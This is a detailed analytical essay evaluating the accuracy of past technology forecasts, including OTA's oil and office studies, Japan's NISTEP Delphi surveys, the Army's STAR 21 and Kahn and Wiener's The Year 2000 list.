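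These errors partly cancelled out. Production outside the Communist countries was about 43 million barrels a day in 1985, against OTA's range of 49 to 60 million, a smaller error than the one for OPEC alone. OTA also forecast total supply outside the Communist countries, which includes those countries' exports. It printed two ranges for 1985, 45 to 60 million in the summary and 47 to 60 million in the body. If the Communist countries exported two or three million barrels a day, supply was within the summary's range but below the body's. The Communist bloc no longer existed in 2000, so a scorer has to decide how to treat its former members. On most choices, production was slightly above the top of OTA's range for that year.

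OTA's main conclusion was that world production of conventional oil was "highly likely" to show little or no increase. The Energy Information Administration's (EIA) totals, which include a little unconventional oil, stayed below their 1979 level until 1994 and were 13% above it in 2000. Whether 13% in 21 years counts as "little" is debatable, but the forecast was much more accurate than some of its rivals. OTA had criticised an EIA model in which the oil price drove production. That model projected a supply of 70 to 90 million barrels a day outside the Communist countries in 1995, but production there turned out to be under 60 million.

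OTA was wrong about what its supply forecast meant for the United States. Its director, John Gibbons, wrote in the preface that the country would "most likely" not be able to increase its oil imports above their current level. The United States imported 8.5 million barrels a day in 1979, before the price shock had taken full effect, 6.9 million in 1980, and 11.5 million in 2000. Gibbons had inferred flat American imports from a flat world supply, which follows only if demand in other countries doesn't fall and American oilfields don't decline too far. For a senator deciding how much to spend on synthetic fuels, the import forecast mattered more than the supply forecast.

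### Computers in the office

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) was closer to OTA's usual approach. Two congressional committees responsible for labour wanted to know how computers would affect office jobs, skills and working conditions. The advisory panel included managers from IBM, AT&T and an insurance company, as well as officials from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Nine-to-Five, an association of working women.

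OTA confidently predicted that computers would make it cheaper to collect, process and distribute information, that organisations would gather more kinds of information and use it for new purposes, and that many new information services would appear. All of this happened. But OTA gave no dates or amounts, and the trends were already well under way by 1985, so it is hard to see how the predictions could have been wrong. A forecaster who simply extended the trends would have predicted much the same.

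OTA was far more cautious about employment, where it expected computers to have two opposing effects. Each office worker would be able to do more, so a given amount of work would need fewer workers. Cheaper information would also increase the demand for it, which would create more work. The number of jobs would depend largely on which effect was stronger, and OTA warned of "large areas of uncertainty".

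Vary Coates, who directed the study, said it concluded that growth in office employment would slow over the next ten years, with a possible decline starting in the 1990s. US clerical employment did roughly level off in the 1990s, while the number of managers and professionals kept growing. The forecast therefore looks accurate for clerks but inaccurate for office workers as a whole. Coates described the decline only as "possible," so that part of the forecast can't be proved wrong.

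The report also quotes a finding from OTA's 1984 study of factory automation that white-collar workers would make up a larger share of manufacturing employment. This prediction at least gives a direction and can be checked against official employment statistics. But it gives no date or amount, so a rise of half a percentage point in any later year would confirm it.

Both automation studies were still useful for pointing Congress to the right subjects. The office study has chapters on working from home, sending office work abroad and keeping data confidential. All three became larger issues after 1985, so the chapters have held up well as attention claims. But a committee could not have used them, or the statements about cheaper computing, to estimate how many clerks to retrain.

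### Looking back at the telephone

Between 1971 and 1977 the US National Science Foundation paid for 43 technology assessments. It also funded some retrospective technology assessments, in which researchers take an old technology whose effects they know and ask what an assessor could have foreseen at the start. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) did this for the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Vary Coates later directed OTA's office study.

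The best known of these studies is about the telephone. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues collected what people had said between 1876 and the Second World War about its social effects, then asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why.

Elon University has summarised the predictions about the telephone in Pool's 1983 book. People expected it to further democracy and help grassroots organisers. They also thought it would let people move out of cities and work more flexibly, lead to further advances in communication networks, and change marketing, politics and the way armies fight. Many of these predictions sound right today, but some are more specific than others. The prediction about politics would hold for nearly any new means of communication, while the one about people leaving cities can be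 checked against a census.

Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, made one of the best forecasts. In 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing the business he thought they should build. Most telephones then joined just two places, such as an owner's house and factory. Bell described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any of them to any other, and eventually connections between cities. He was predicting both that such a system was feasible and that people would adopt it, and his description broadly matches the telephone system of the twentieth century.

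The forecast that the telephone would defeat crime was inaccurate. Pool noticed that it came from journalists and reformers, not from the people building the telephone system or experts in law enforcement. The journalists and reformers saw how a telephone would help a householder call the police, but gave less thought to how criminals would use one.

Pool concluded that the good forecasters had understood both the technology and the market. Bell and his business partners had to work out what the equipment could do and who would pay for it, and a mistake about either would have cost them money. OTA's later oil forecasts fit this conclusion, because they misjudged customers more than geology.

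However, Bell could also work to make his forecast come true. His letter was a business plan addressed to people who could carry it out, so its accuracy partly reflects the company's success. An assessor advising a legislature has much less influence over the outcome, and can't expect to match Bell's record by copying his reasoning. A study of the telephone also leaves out inventors who made equally careful plans for products that failed.

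Pool also found that the telephone had opposing effects on cities. It helped firms and families move out of city centres, but it also made skyscrapers practical, because without it buildings would have needed far too many lifts for messengers. Someone who predicted in 1880 that the telephone would empty the cities and someone who predicted the opposite could both have found supporting evidence by 1930. To decide between them, a scorer would have to estimate how cities would have grown without telephones, which historians still can't do with much confidence.

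Choosing the telephone makes the forecasters' task look easier than it was, since everyone now knows that people adopted it. In the 1970s other researchers assessed how the video telephone would affect society, but hardly anyone bought the one AT&T had started selling in 1970.

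## National expert surveys in Japan and Europe

Japan's national technology surveys are easier to check than reports to a legislature, because each consists of hundreds of short statements with a forecast year attached. Yokoo (2011) writes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that Japan is the only country that has repeated such surveys without a break since the 1970s. In two large reviews of surveys published between 1971 and 2001, experts judged that about 70% of the topics they examined had come true at least in part. That is double the 35% that Mullins found for other long-range forecasts, but the Japanese reviewers did not check the forecast dates and counted partial successes as full ones.

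### How a question becomes a date

Committees of specialists write the topics. One topic in the 2015 survey was an AI that can referee sport, according to Kishimoto and Tomizawa. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) describes how people answered the questions on that survey's 932 topics.

Respondents first rated their knowledge of a topic as high, medium, low or none, and those who chose "none" skipped it. About 60% of the rest chose "low", so many of the experts were answering outside their specialism. They then rated the topic's importance and a few other qualities, and answered separately on its technical realisation and its use in Japanese society. For each, those who thought it would happen picked a single year between 2015 and 2050, and the other options were the same as in the later questionnaire. NISTEP used the median year as the forecast.

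Suppose seven experts choose 2020, 2020, 2022, 2025, 2030, 2030 and 2040 for the AI referee, and four others say it will never happen. The median is 2025, because NISTEP counts only people who named a year. If NISTEP counted the four "never" answers as later than any date, the median would be 2030. The median therefore reflects only the views of experts who expect success, so readers also need the share of "never" and "don't know" answers.

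Respondents also prefer round numbers. In the first round, the median year for technical realisation was 2020 or 2025 for 607 of 931 topics. A forecast of 2025 therefore means little more than "the mid-2020s", and the five-year periods in NISTEP's later questionnaire probably lose little information.

In September 2014, 4,309 people answered NISTEP's survey. In October NISTEP showed them the results and asked the same questions, and 1,933 replied. The median date for technical realisation moved later for 22% of topics, usually by two or three years, and earlier for 6%. The range containing the middle half of the answers narrowed for 41% of topics, and for 57% when the question was about the date of use in society. Ratings of importance hardly changed.

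Respondents kept about 85% of their first answers on technical dates and moved 11% towards the most common answer. People who had given early dates tended to move them later, and people who had given very late dates moved them earlier, sometimes by more than ten years.

Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which ran the early surveys, wrote in its *Outline of the Technology Forecast Survey Report* (1977) that people who are unsure of their answer will probably side with the majority. If so, the range of answers narrows in the second round because unsure respondents have followed the others, which is no reason to trust the forecast date more.

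Some of the change between rounds also came from people dropping out. Yokoo and Koshiba found that, overall, the first-round answers of people who dropped out differed from those of people who stayed by more than the results changed between rounds. Earlier surveys had kept more than 80% of their respondents. Still, among people who answered both rounds, the dates shifted for 20% to 30% of topics. NISTEP based its 2015 analysis on the first round to avoid losing unusual opinions.

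### What the reviewers counted

NISTEP began checking old surveys when it prepared the 1992 one, and it added another to the list with each new survey. For the 2010 survey, it divided 4,320 topics from five old surveys among the new survey's twelve expert panels. The panels discussed each topic and rated it fully realised, partly realised or not realised. "Partly realised" covered topics of which only some elements had come true, and topics that had come true on one reading but not on another. About 70% of the topics were rated fully or partly realised.

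A second large review gave almost the same result, with about 70% of topics having come true at least in part. NISTEP commissioned it from the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, which summarised it in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the 2001 survey, 384 that had appeared only in the 1997 survey, and 147 from 1992 that earlier reviewers had marked as unrealised. Staff first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. Where they found nothing conclusive, they surveyed NISTEP's network of experts online. People with forecasting experience then decided the final ratings in meetings and interviews.

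The 147 old failures probably made this a slightly harder test, but the rules were generous to vague topics. A topic could count as "partly realised" if its definition was unclear but something like it had happened to some extent. The earlier panels had been lenient too. In 2009 they gave the same rating to a 1992 prediction that scientists would explain how thought relates to the activity of neurons, and to another that someone would develop AI that imitates the brain's thought processes. Such predictions are hard to rate as unrealised once research has made any progress.

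Reviews of the same survey sometimes disagreed. In 1994, reviewers found that 84% of the topics from the 1977 survey had come true at least in part. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, gives 68% for that survey, presumably from a later review. Technologies are seldom lost once achieved, so the difference probably comes from stricter judges or a different choice of topics. The judges were also not independent of the surveys. NISTEP's panels were working on its next survey, and Cuhls notes that the Institute for Future Engineering, under its earlier name, had helped to run the surveys.

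The 70% figure does not measure whether the experts got the timing right. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare forecast years with actual years because it is often hard to establish when something was first realised. Of the topics that experts had expected to be realised only after the date of a review, 20% to 30% had already been realised at least partly by then.

In some fields, the dates experts predicted seem to have been of little use. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life sciences topics to come true in 2010 or later, but the panels judged that 29 of them had done so at least in part by the end of 2009. That is 63%, not much below the 68% for all topics in the survey. But in energy and in space, only one or two of the topics with late dates had come true early.

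The figure also doesn't show how many people took up a technology. Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, give an example from outside the Delphi surveys. In 1991 Japan's Economic Planning Agency projected that the domestic market for personal communications would reach about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010 if a breakthrough occurred. The market for personal mobile phones was already about $10 billion in 1999 and had passed $20 billion by 2005. A reviewer who asked only whether mobile phones had reached the market would have marked the agency right. Many Delphi topics are about widespread use, so the surveys do cover adoption to some extent, although Washida and Yahata say the method cannot measure it at all. But reviewers could rate such a topic "partly realised" without saying how far the technology had spread.

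### Why fewer topics came true in full

The share of topics that had fully come true about twenty years later fell with each survey. The Institute for Future Engineering investigated why in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. The table combines the study's results with two facts about each survey's topics.

| Survey | Reviewed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected relatively soon | Topics about widespread use |
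|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% | 19% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% | 25% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% | 26% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% | 27% |

The apparent decline in Japanese experts' forecasting accuracy may partly reflect changes in the questions. Topics come true more often when experts expect them soon, and such topics had almost disappeared by 1992. Topics about widespread use became more common, and the share of topics about explaining a phenomenon rose from 1% to 6%. The institute says widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so reviewers often rate such topics "partly realised".

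The steep drop in short-term topics in 1987 and 1992 could help explain why the fully realised share fell from 20% to 16% and then to 10% in those surveys. The drop can't explain the earlier fall from 28% to 21% between the 1971 and 1977 surveys, because short-term topics became more common in those years. The increase in topics about widespread use fits that fall better, as does the jump in "partly realised" ratings from 36% to 63%. But different people judged each survey, and stricter standards for full realisation would produce the same pattern.

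Experts had rated the few fully realised topics from the 1992 survey as important, whereas many of the important topics from 1971 remained unrealised. The later survey's full successes may therefore have been more useful to a ministry, despite its lower realisation rate.

### Which fields did well, and why topics failed

Yokoo reports that topics on the environment, safety, health and the life sciences came true most often if partial successes count. Information and communication technology had the highest rate of full realisation. Transport and energy did worst. Topics that experts had rated unimportant generally came true less often, although some in information technology did come true.

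The panels also chose a reason for each failed topic. Technical difficulty was the most common overall, and accounted for more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health. Examples from the 1992 survey include an HIV vaccine, which experts had expected by 2003, and extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors, expected by 2008. Cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans.

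Forecasts about communications often failed because engineers solved the problem in a different way. The Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010) attributes about 30% of the field's failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to rival technologies. In one of these, experts had expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004.

Other topics failed because people did not want them or could not agree on them. The panels said that electronic newspapers sent by broadcast signal had not caught on by 2001 because demand was low. They said that social problems had kept organ transplants from approaching European and American levels, and had kept Japan from putting any disposal technology into use for its most radioactive waste. Knowing how a technology works does not help much in forecasting these outcomes.

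Cuhls is among the specialists who think accuracy is the wrong test. She manages foresight projects at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, which worked with NISTEP on the 1992 and 1997 surveys, and she calls direct evaluation of the predictions "nonsense". Her main reason is that a forecast can fail because officials change their priorities and stop funding the technology. Official support can also help a forecast succeed. Cuhls says the Delphi results led the ministries to give Japanese companies a clear signal in 1972 to bet on the fax machine, so that forecast may have helped to bring about its own success.

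The objection is fair, but the reasons the panels gave for failure suggest that it doesn't apply to most of the unrealised topics. If officials had deliberately dropped most of them, the panels should have cited low demand or social problems more often than technical difficulty.

### Online services, cloned sheep and cancer

The experts surveyed predicted online services well. In 1971 they expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1987 they expected people all over Japan to trade second-hand goods through a network by 1994. In 1992 they expected that by 2005 there would be a searchable electronic library of text, pictures and film, and a computer-generated space that distant members of the public could share. The word "internet" does not appear in any of these topics. The experts understood what people would want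 from a network long before they knew which network would provide it, and the failed ISDN topic shows how wrong they could be about the choice of network. A ministry could have used the surveys to prepare for online shopping, but not to choose network equipment.

Mammal cloning was a much worse miss. In 1971 the median forecast was that scientists would be able to breed genetically identical laboratory animals from cultured body cells by 2000. In the 1997 survey, the experts' median forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. Just after they had answered, in February 1997, researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) came out that June.

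The forecast was not quite as bad as it looks, because the Japanese wording referred to practical use, and one cloned sheep does not amount to that. Still, experts who expected a first success within weeks would probably not have put practical use eighteen years away. The 1971 survey's median forecast of 2000 turned out to be close, but Yokoo thinks it meant only that about half of the experts considered cloning possible in the long run.

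She also blames the median, which hides a minority who can see a breakthrough coming. Yokoo and Koshiba give another example from 1986, when physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures than any known before. In a survey a few months earlier, some respondents had suggested in comments that this might come soon, but their comments had no effect on the combined result. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, suggest that organisers look for a better balance between majority and minority opinions. It is hard to see how organisers would know which minority to believe, since nearly every topic has someone who expects it early. They could at least publish the early dates and the reasons people gave for them.

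Experts made the opposite error with cancer. They repeatedly predicted when medicine would learn to stop tumours from spreading to other parts of the body (metastasis), and repeatedly postponed the date. Some surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science.

| Survey | Topic | Forecast year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Practical techniques to prevent metastasis | 1993 | 16 |
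| 1982 | Effective measures against metastasis | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | The same | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | Practical use of effective measures | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2010 | A drug that prevents metastasis | 2023 for the technology, 2032 for general clinical use | 13 and 22 |

The earliest forecast date moved 30 years later in the 33 years between the 1977 and 2010 surveys. When a date stays fifteen to twenty years away, the experts probably hope to solve the problem but don't know how. Someone who saw only one of the surveys could not have known that. Forecasts for city-wide traffic control also kept moving later, from 1983 to 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003, although the panels judged the 1982 version partly realised.

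Like other hit rates, the realisation rates don't count developments that the surveys missed. Kishimoto and Tomizawa's search for topics that mention AI gives some idea of how the choice of topics varies. They found 13 in the 1987 survey, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005, none in 2010, 6 in 2015 and 29 in 2019, and the number rose again in the twelfth survey. The numbers follow the booms in AI research, and the 2010 survey came out at about the time that Kishimoto and Tomizawa say the current boom started. The count is not exact, because some topics may describe AI without using the term. But a survey that looks thirty years ahead should be less sensitive to what is fashionable when its committees meet.

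### Europe, and a rival method

Other countries copied the Japanese model. Germany repeated the 1992 survey a year later, and about 30% of the topics in the next German and Japanese surveys were the same. In *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) found that such surveys have about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 questions. They differ from smaller Delphi studies in how they collect participants' reasons for their answers and how they share those reasons between rounds. The researchers suspect that politics may explain this, since a government may need to show that it has consulted widely. This could make the surveys less accurate, because respondents who see only the median can copy it but can't judge whether the majority has a good argument.

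*The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the estimates that experts gave in Britain's national programme. But a check on a single programme can't reveal a pattern like the one for metastasis, which appears only when a country surveys experts on the same topic repeatedly.

Washida and Yahata argue for replacing conventional forecasts with horizon scanning, in which people collect many small signs of change and build scenarios from them. They report a "predictive value" above 40% for such scenarios, and of 25% to 31% for conventional ones. This is not the positive predictive value that doctors use. In May 2019 Washida and Yahata showed 262 members of the Japanese public 20 old scenarios and asked how far each had become reality. The predictive value is the average share who agreed or somewhat agreed that a scenario was accurate:

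| Scenarios | Method | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2006 | Horizon scanning | 8 | 40.3% |
| Hitotsubashi University students, 2012 | Horizon scanning | 6 | 42.7% |
| NEDO, a Japanese energy and technology agency, 2007 | Technology roadmap | 3 | 24.9% |
| Deloitte, a consultancy, 2014 | Conventional forecasting | 3 | 30.8% |

The comparison is weak evidence for horizon scanning. The NEDO scenarios described Japan around 2025, but the public judged them about six years before then. One had robots building skyscrapers more than a kilometre high, while the horizon-scanning scenarios included a wider gap between rich and poor and a rise in nationalism. People can agree much more easily that inequality has grown than that robots are building such towers, whichever method produced the scenario. Washida was also closely connected with the horizon-scanning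 scenarios, which did better in the comparison. He had co-written the work that the 2006 scenarios came from, and he teaches at the business school whose students wrote the 2012 ones.

Washida and Yahata left NISTEP's Delphi forecasts out of the test because the forecasts did not describe social change for the general public and looked as far ahead as 2030. Comparing Washida and Yahata's 40% with the Delphi surveys' 70% therefore can't show which method is better, since the 40% measures public opinion about broad social trends and the 70% measures expert opinion about whether particular technologies exist.

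## Military technology forecasts

Armed forces have to look further ahead than most organisations. Kott and Perconti point out that a major American weapon can take twenty years to get from concept to first use, and the science behind it another ten. Two reviews of American military forecasts reached very different results. In 2008, senior Army scientists gave *STAR 21*, the National Research Council's 1992 study for the Army, a grade of about C. Ten years later, Kott and Perconti found that a set of forecasts from the same decade was 76% accurate. Much of the difference comes from what the reviewers counted and what they accepted as success.

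### A report card for *STAR 21*

Thomas Killion, the Army's chief scientist, wanted to know how good STAR21's predictions had been. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) sent parts of STAR21 to senior scientists and engineers in Army laboratories and interviewed them, mostly by telephone or email. They sorted the experts' verdicts into five categories and graded each section. They refer to 104 topics, but their full lists have 106 entries, partly because a few topics appear twice.

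| Verdict in 2008 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Computer speeds, biosensors, more efficient diesel engines |
| Underestimated | 6 | Computer memory, distributed processing, optoelectronics |
| Overestimated | 27 | Electromagnetic guns, automated target recognition |
| Wrong | 23 | A computer language for controlling battles, making chips near the front |
| Missed | 22 | The internet, wireless communication, robots that deal with roadside bombs |

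Only about a quarter of all the entries were right, but that total includes the misses, which *STAR 21* never forecast. Of the 84 entries it did forecast, 33% were about right, or 40% counting the six that progressed faster than expected. That is close to the 35% that Mullins found for other long-range forecasts. The comparison is loose because the Army's experts commented on whatever struck them instead of reviewing every statement.

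Few reviewers of old forecasts list misses, but this list allows a rough estimate of sensitivity, the share of actual developments that the panels foresaw. The entries rated right, underestimated or missed cover 56 developments, of which the panels foresaw 34, or 61%. The true figure is uncertain because nobody compiled the list of misses systematically.

The panels overestimated progress in the technologies they picked far more often than they underestimated it, whereas the Tauri Group found forecasts equally likely to be too early or too late. But many of the technologies the panels left out, including some of the fastest-moving, progressed faster than expected.

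The grades are a poor guide to accuracy. Ten of the nineteen sections got a B, seven a C and two a D, which averages out slightly above C. Both Ds went to sections on manufacturing, which the experts criticised for being too short as well as for containing errors. The experts also had an interest in the exercise, as they told Lyons and colleagues that such studies help them justify their programmes and budgets to the Army's leaders. Lyons, a former director of the Army Research Laboratory, was also one of the two people who assessed the section on computers, AI and robotics.

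### How the panels missed the Web

*STAR 21* (1992) came closer to forecasting the World Wide Web than Lyons and colleagues suggest when they call the Web the most significant change the report missed. Its computer panel forecast "massively distributed worldwide networks" by 2020, with connections available anywhere in the field. The panel also expected people to move easily between text, photographs, video and synthesised speech using hypermedia, a technology "just beginning to emerge".

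Those are most of the Web's components, but the panel was thinking about equipment for commanders and their staff. It did not foresee a public network to which anyone could add a page, or that soldiers would use blogs to tell each other what was happening on the battlefield, as they were by 2008. Japan's experts, by contrast, had foreseen what the public would do online but expected the wrong network.

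Timing made the task harder. *STAR 21* took four years and came out two years before Netscape released its browser. The US Air Force finished a similar study in 1995, after little more than a year, and did foresee the spread of the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation. By then the public was already using web browsers, so the Air Force's advisers had much less to predict. Lyons and colleagues recommend that future studies take no more than eighteen months. That would make them more current, but a faster *STAR 21* would have come out in 1990, when the Web was even less developed.

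*STAR 21* does cover some of the 22 topics counted as misses. The experts read only the sections in their own field, mostly from a summary volume. They said the report had missed information security and information overload, but the National Research Council's summary discusses both. It names viruses and sabotage as parts of future computer warfare, and says a system must give commanders the information they need without overwhelming them. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that very small drones and satellite navigation also appear elsewhere in the study, so counting misses requires searching the whole report first.

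### Verdicts that expire

Neural networks are computing systems made of many simple units that work in parallel, loosely like brain cells. In 1992 the National Research Council's panels disagreed about them. The computer panel saw "no convincing argument" that their resemblance to brains would make them more intelligent than other designs, though it noted some spectacular successes in recognising patterns. The electronics panel thought they "could bring revolutionary changes to military systems" if enough people worked on the hardware. The optics panel expected networks that ran on light to recognise targets and understand speech.

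The electronics panel's forecast for neural networks now looks like one of the best in the study, and the computer panel looks too cautious. Language models, speech recognition and the software that picks out objects in drone footage all use neural networks today. In 2008, however, the sceptics seemed to be right. The Army's experts said that neural nets had not taken hold, "at least not in the Army", and Lyons and colleagues listed them under both overestimated and wrong forecasts.

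The verdict of "overestimated" is still correct about timing, because the panels were asked about technology that would be available in ten to fifteen years, and neural networks took longer. The verdict of "wrong" is no longer correct, because it was about whether neural networks would work at all, and they now do. A scorer in 2026 would still find errors in the details. The electronics panel expected compact special hardware with "little dependence on software", and the optics panel expected light to do the computing, but most of today's networks are software running on electronic chips.

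Other verdicts came too early. The computer panel expected walking and running robots to be in use by 2020. The experts marked this forecast wrong in 2008 because the Army had shown little interest in existing robots. By 2020 the American company Boston Dynamics was selling a four-legged robot to businesses.

A judgement that a forecast was correct can also become outdated. A prediction about a combined engine and drive system for vehicles was listed as correct because one expert said in 2008 that the system "is going to happen", which was itself a forecast. The experts also judged several technologies by whether the Army planned to use them in Future Combat Systems, a family of new vehicles and robots. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, calls that programme "visionary but ill-fated" and argues that planners in the 1990s should have known its technology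 was decades away.

### Five visions of 2020

Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from five sources: the novel *The War in 2020* by US Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters, an article in *US News & World Report*, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a think-tank report by Michael Vickers, and accounts of an Army project called Army After Next. O'Hanlon's book supplied the most statements, 33, and the novel the fewest, 12. Some statements had more than one source.

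Only the Army project resembles a formal assessment, and it contributed just 14 statements, so the high score is weak evidence of how well official panels forecast. Kott and Perconti also left out works that gave no clear date or were too broad to judge, and did not cover naval, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Kott and Perconti used a much easier test of success than the 2008 review did. A technology counted if someone in the developed world had built a complete system and either qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into service, even as an experiment. The walking robots that failed in the 2008 review because the Army was not interested could have passed this test. Kott and Perconti reason that whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and on whether there is a war, which a technology forecaster should not have to predict. That is fair for a claim about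 feasibility, but an army that wants to know what it will face also needs to know what its opponents will buy.

The ten raters made 637 judgements, skipping statements outside their expertise. Each statement got a score from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", and 71 of the 81 ended up at one extreme or the other. The three overall results measure different things:

- The average score was **0.76**.
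- The share of statements that were at least half true was **0.81**, or 66 of 81.
- The share that pointed to a promising and active area of research was **0.89**, or 72 of 81.

The last figure is the least useful as a measure of accuracy. It rests on Kott and Perconti's own judgement and treats the forecasts as claims about which technologies would get attention, so a weapon that researchers pursue for fifty years without success could pass every time. Counting only statements that were more than half true would give 0.73.

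All these figures are for forecasts with their caveats removed. They are far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but Fye's team scored different forecasts and applied a stricter rule about dates.

### The gap between information and physical technologies

Kott and Perconti found that accuracy varied widely by subject. Statements about sensors averaged 0.95, those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and those about command and control 0.81. The averages were lower for statements about weapons that hit targets out of sight (0.75), protection (0.67), vehicles and other platforms (0.66), and weapons fired directly at a visible target (0.50). Overall, the 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical ones 0.65.

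To check whether chance could explain this, they classed each statement as valid or not and applied a chi-squared test. The test compares the two shares with those expected if both groups were equally easy to forecast.

| A statement is valid if it is | Information | Physical | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half true | 36 of 38 (95%) | 30 of 43 (70%) | 0.0044 |
| More than half true | 32 of 38 (84%) | 27 of 43 (63%) | 0.035 |

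If the groups were really alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a thousand under the first rule and about 35 times in a thousand under the second. These figures overstate the evidence because the test treats the statements as independent. At least six of the sixteen statements about command and control are versions of one idea, that commanders and soldiers will share a live picture of the battlefield, so they would tend to come true or fail together.

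A much older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. The list was not a formal assessment for a public body, but it is long and has a clear deadline. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate the forecasts. About 80% of those in computing and communication had come true by the deadline, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

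Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight experts graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% passed. The four best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

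Other scorers got similar totals. The futurist Andy Hines went through the same list and found that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the book, allowing a margin around each date, and counted 12 (37.5%) as correct.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser notes that they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with probabilities from one in six to five in six. That suggests they gave each of the hundred innovations on the main list a chance of more than 83%, in which case they were badly overconfident. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future", but that is hard to reconcile with listing a hundred innovations and setting a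 deadline for them.

### Why forecasts about information did better

Albright credits steady trends, since computing and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967 and continued to do so. But Kott has found a regular trend in physical weapons too. He compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank by the energy they can direct at a target, per second and per kilogram of the whole system. Since the 1830s this figure has doubled about every fifteen years. He puts the doubling time for computer chips at about two years.

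The speed of a trend matters because it determines how much a wrong guess about the requirements will cost:

**Error in years = doubling time × log₂(factor by which the forecaster misjudged the performance needed)**

If a forecaster extends the trend correctly but the device needs three times the performance expected, the trend must continue for about 1.6 more doublings. For chips, this makes the forecast about three years too early, which hardly matters over a thirty-year horizon. Because gun performance doubles more slowly, the same error makes a gun forecast about 24 years too early, and a reviewer will mark it wrong.

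This supports Albright's explanation, but his advice to look for sustained trends is harder to follow than it sounds. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) points out that someone in 1966 who extended past rates of change in transport, new materials and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. Those trends had also looked sustained. Albright knew in hindsight which trends had lasted, an advantage Kahn and Wiener did not have when they made their forecasts.

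Forecasters also can't infer from a trend which device will deliver the improvement. *STAR 21* was about right on computer speeds. But its electronics panel expected signal-processing chips to be made of gallium arsenide, and silicon kept pace. The panel also overestimated very large single-wafer devices, which proved too expensive.

Another possible explanation is that information technologies face fewer obstacles from physics and regulators. Kott and Perconti's results partly test this, because they counted a forecast as correct if a working system existed anywhere in the world. Slow procurement or one country's regulations would therefore rarely have made a forecast fail. The gap appeared anyway, which suggests that physical limits matter more, at least for weapons. For example, the Army's experts said in 2008 that the power supply for an electromagnetic gun was too big for a combat vehicle,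 and that designers of powered exoskeletons had trouble finding enough power to run them.

For civilian technology, public demand and consent probably matter more. Kay, for example, thought automated grocery and department stores were feasible but unwanted. Even that judgment looks dated, since many supermarkets now have customers scan their own shopping.

Loose wording also explains some of the gap. One information technology statement was that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield", and another was that multispectral sensors would be available, though satellites had carried them since the 1970s. By contrast, one of the physical statements described a crewed combat vehicle that an aircraft would carry at up to 200 kilometres an hour over more than 1,500 kilometres. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" was also much easier to satisfy than their forecast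 of human hibernation lasting months.

But wording can't be the whole explanation. Some of the information forecasts were quite specific, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, or a battlefield picture that updates about every 20 seconds. Some of the physical forecasts were easy, such as the use of drones as scouts. The 81 statements also include contradictions. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. Two forecasts about lasers also contradict each other, as do two information forecasts about sending images over battlefield networks. These contradictions guarantee at least two failures among the 43 physical forecasts and one among the 38 information forecasts, which is far too few to produce the gap between the two groups.

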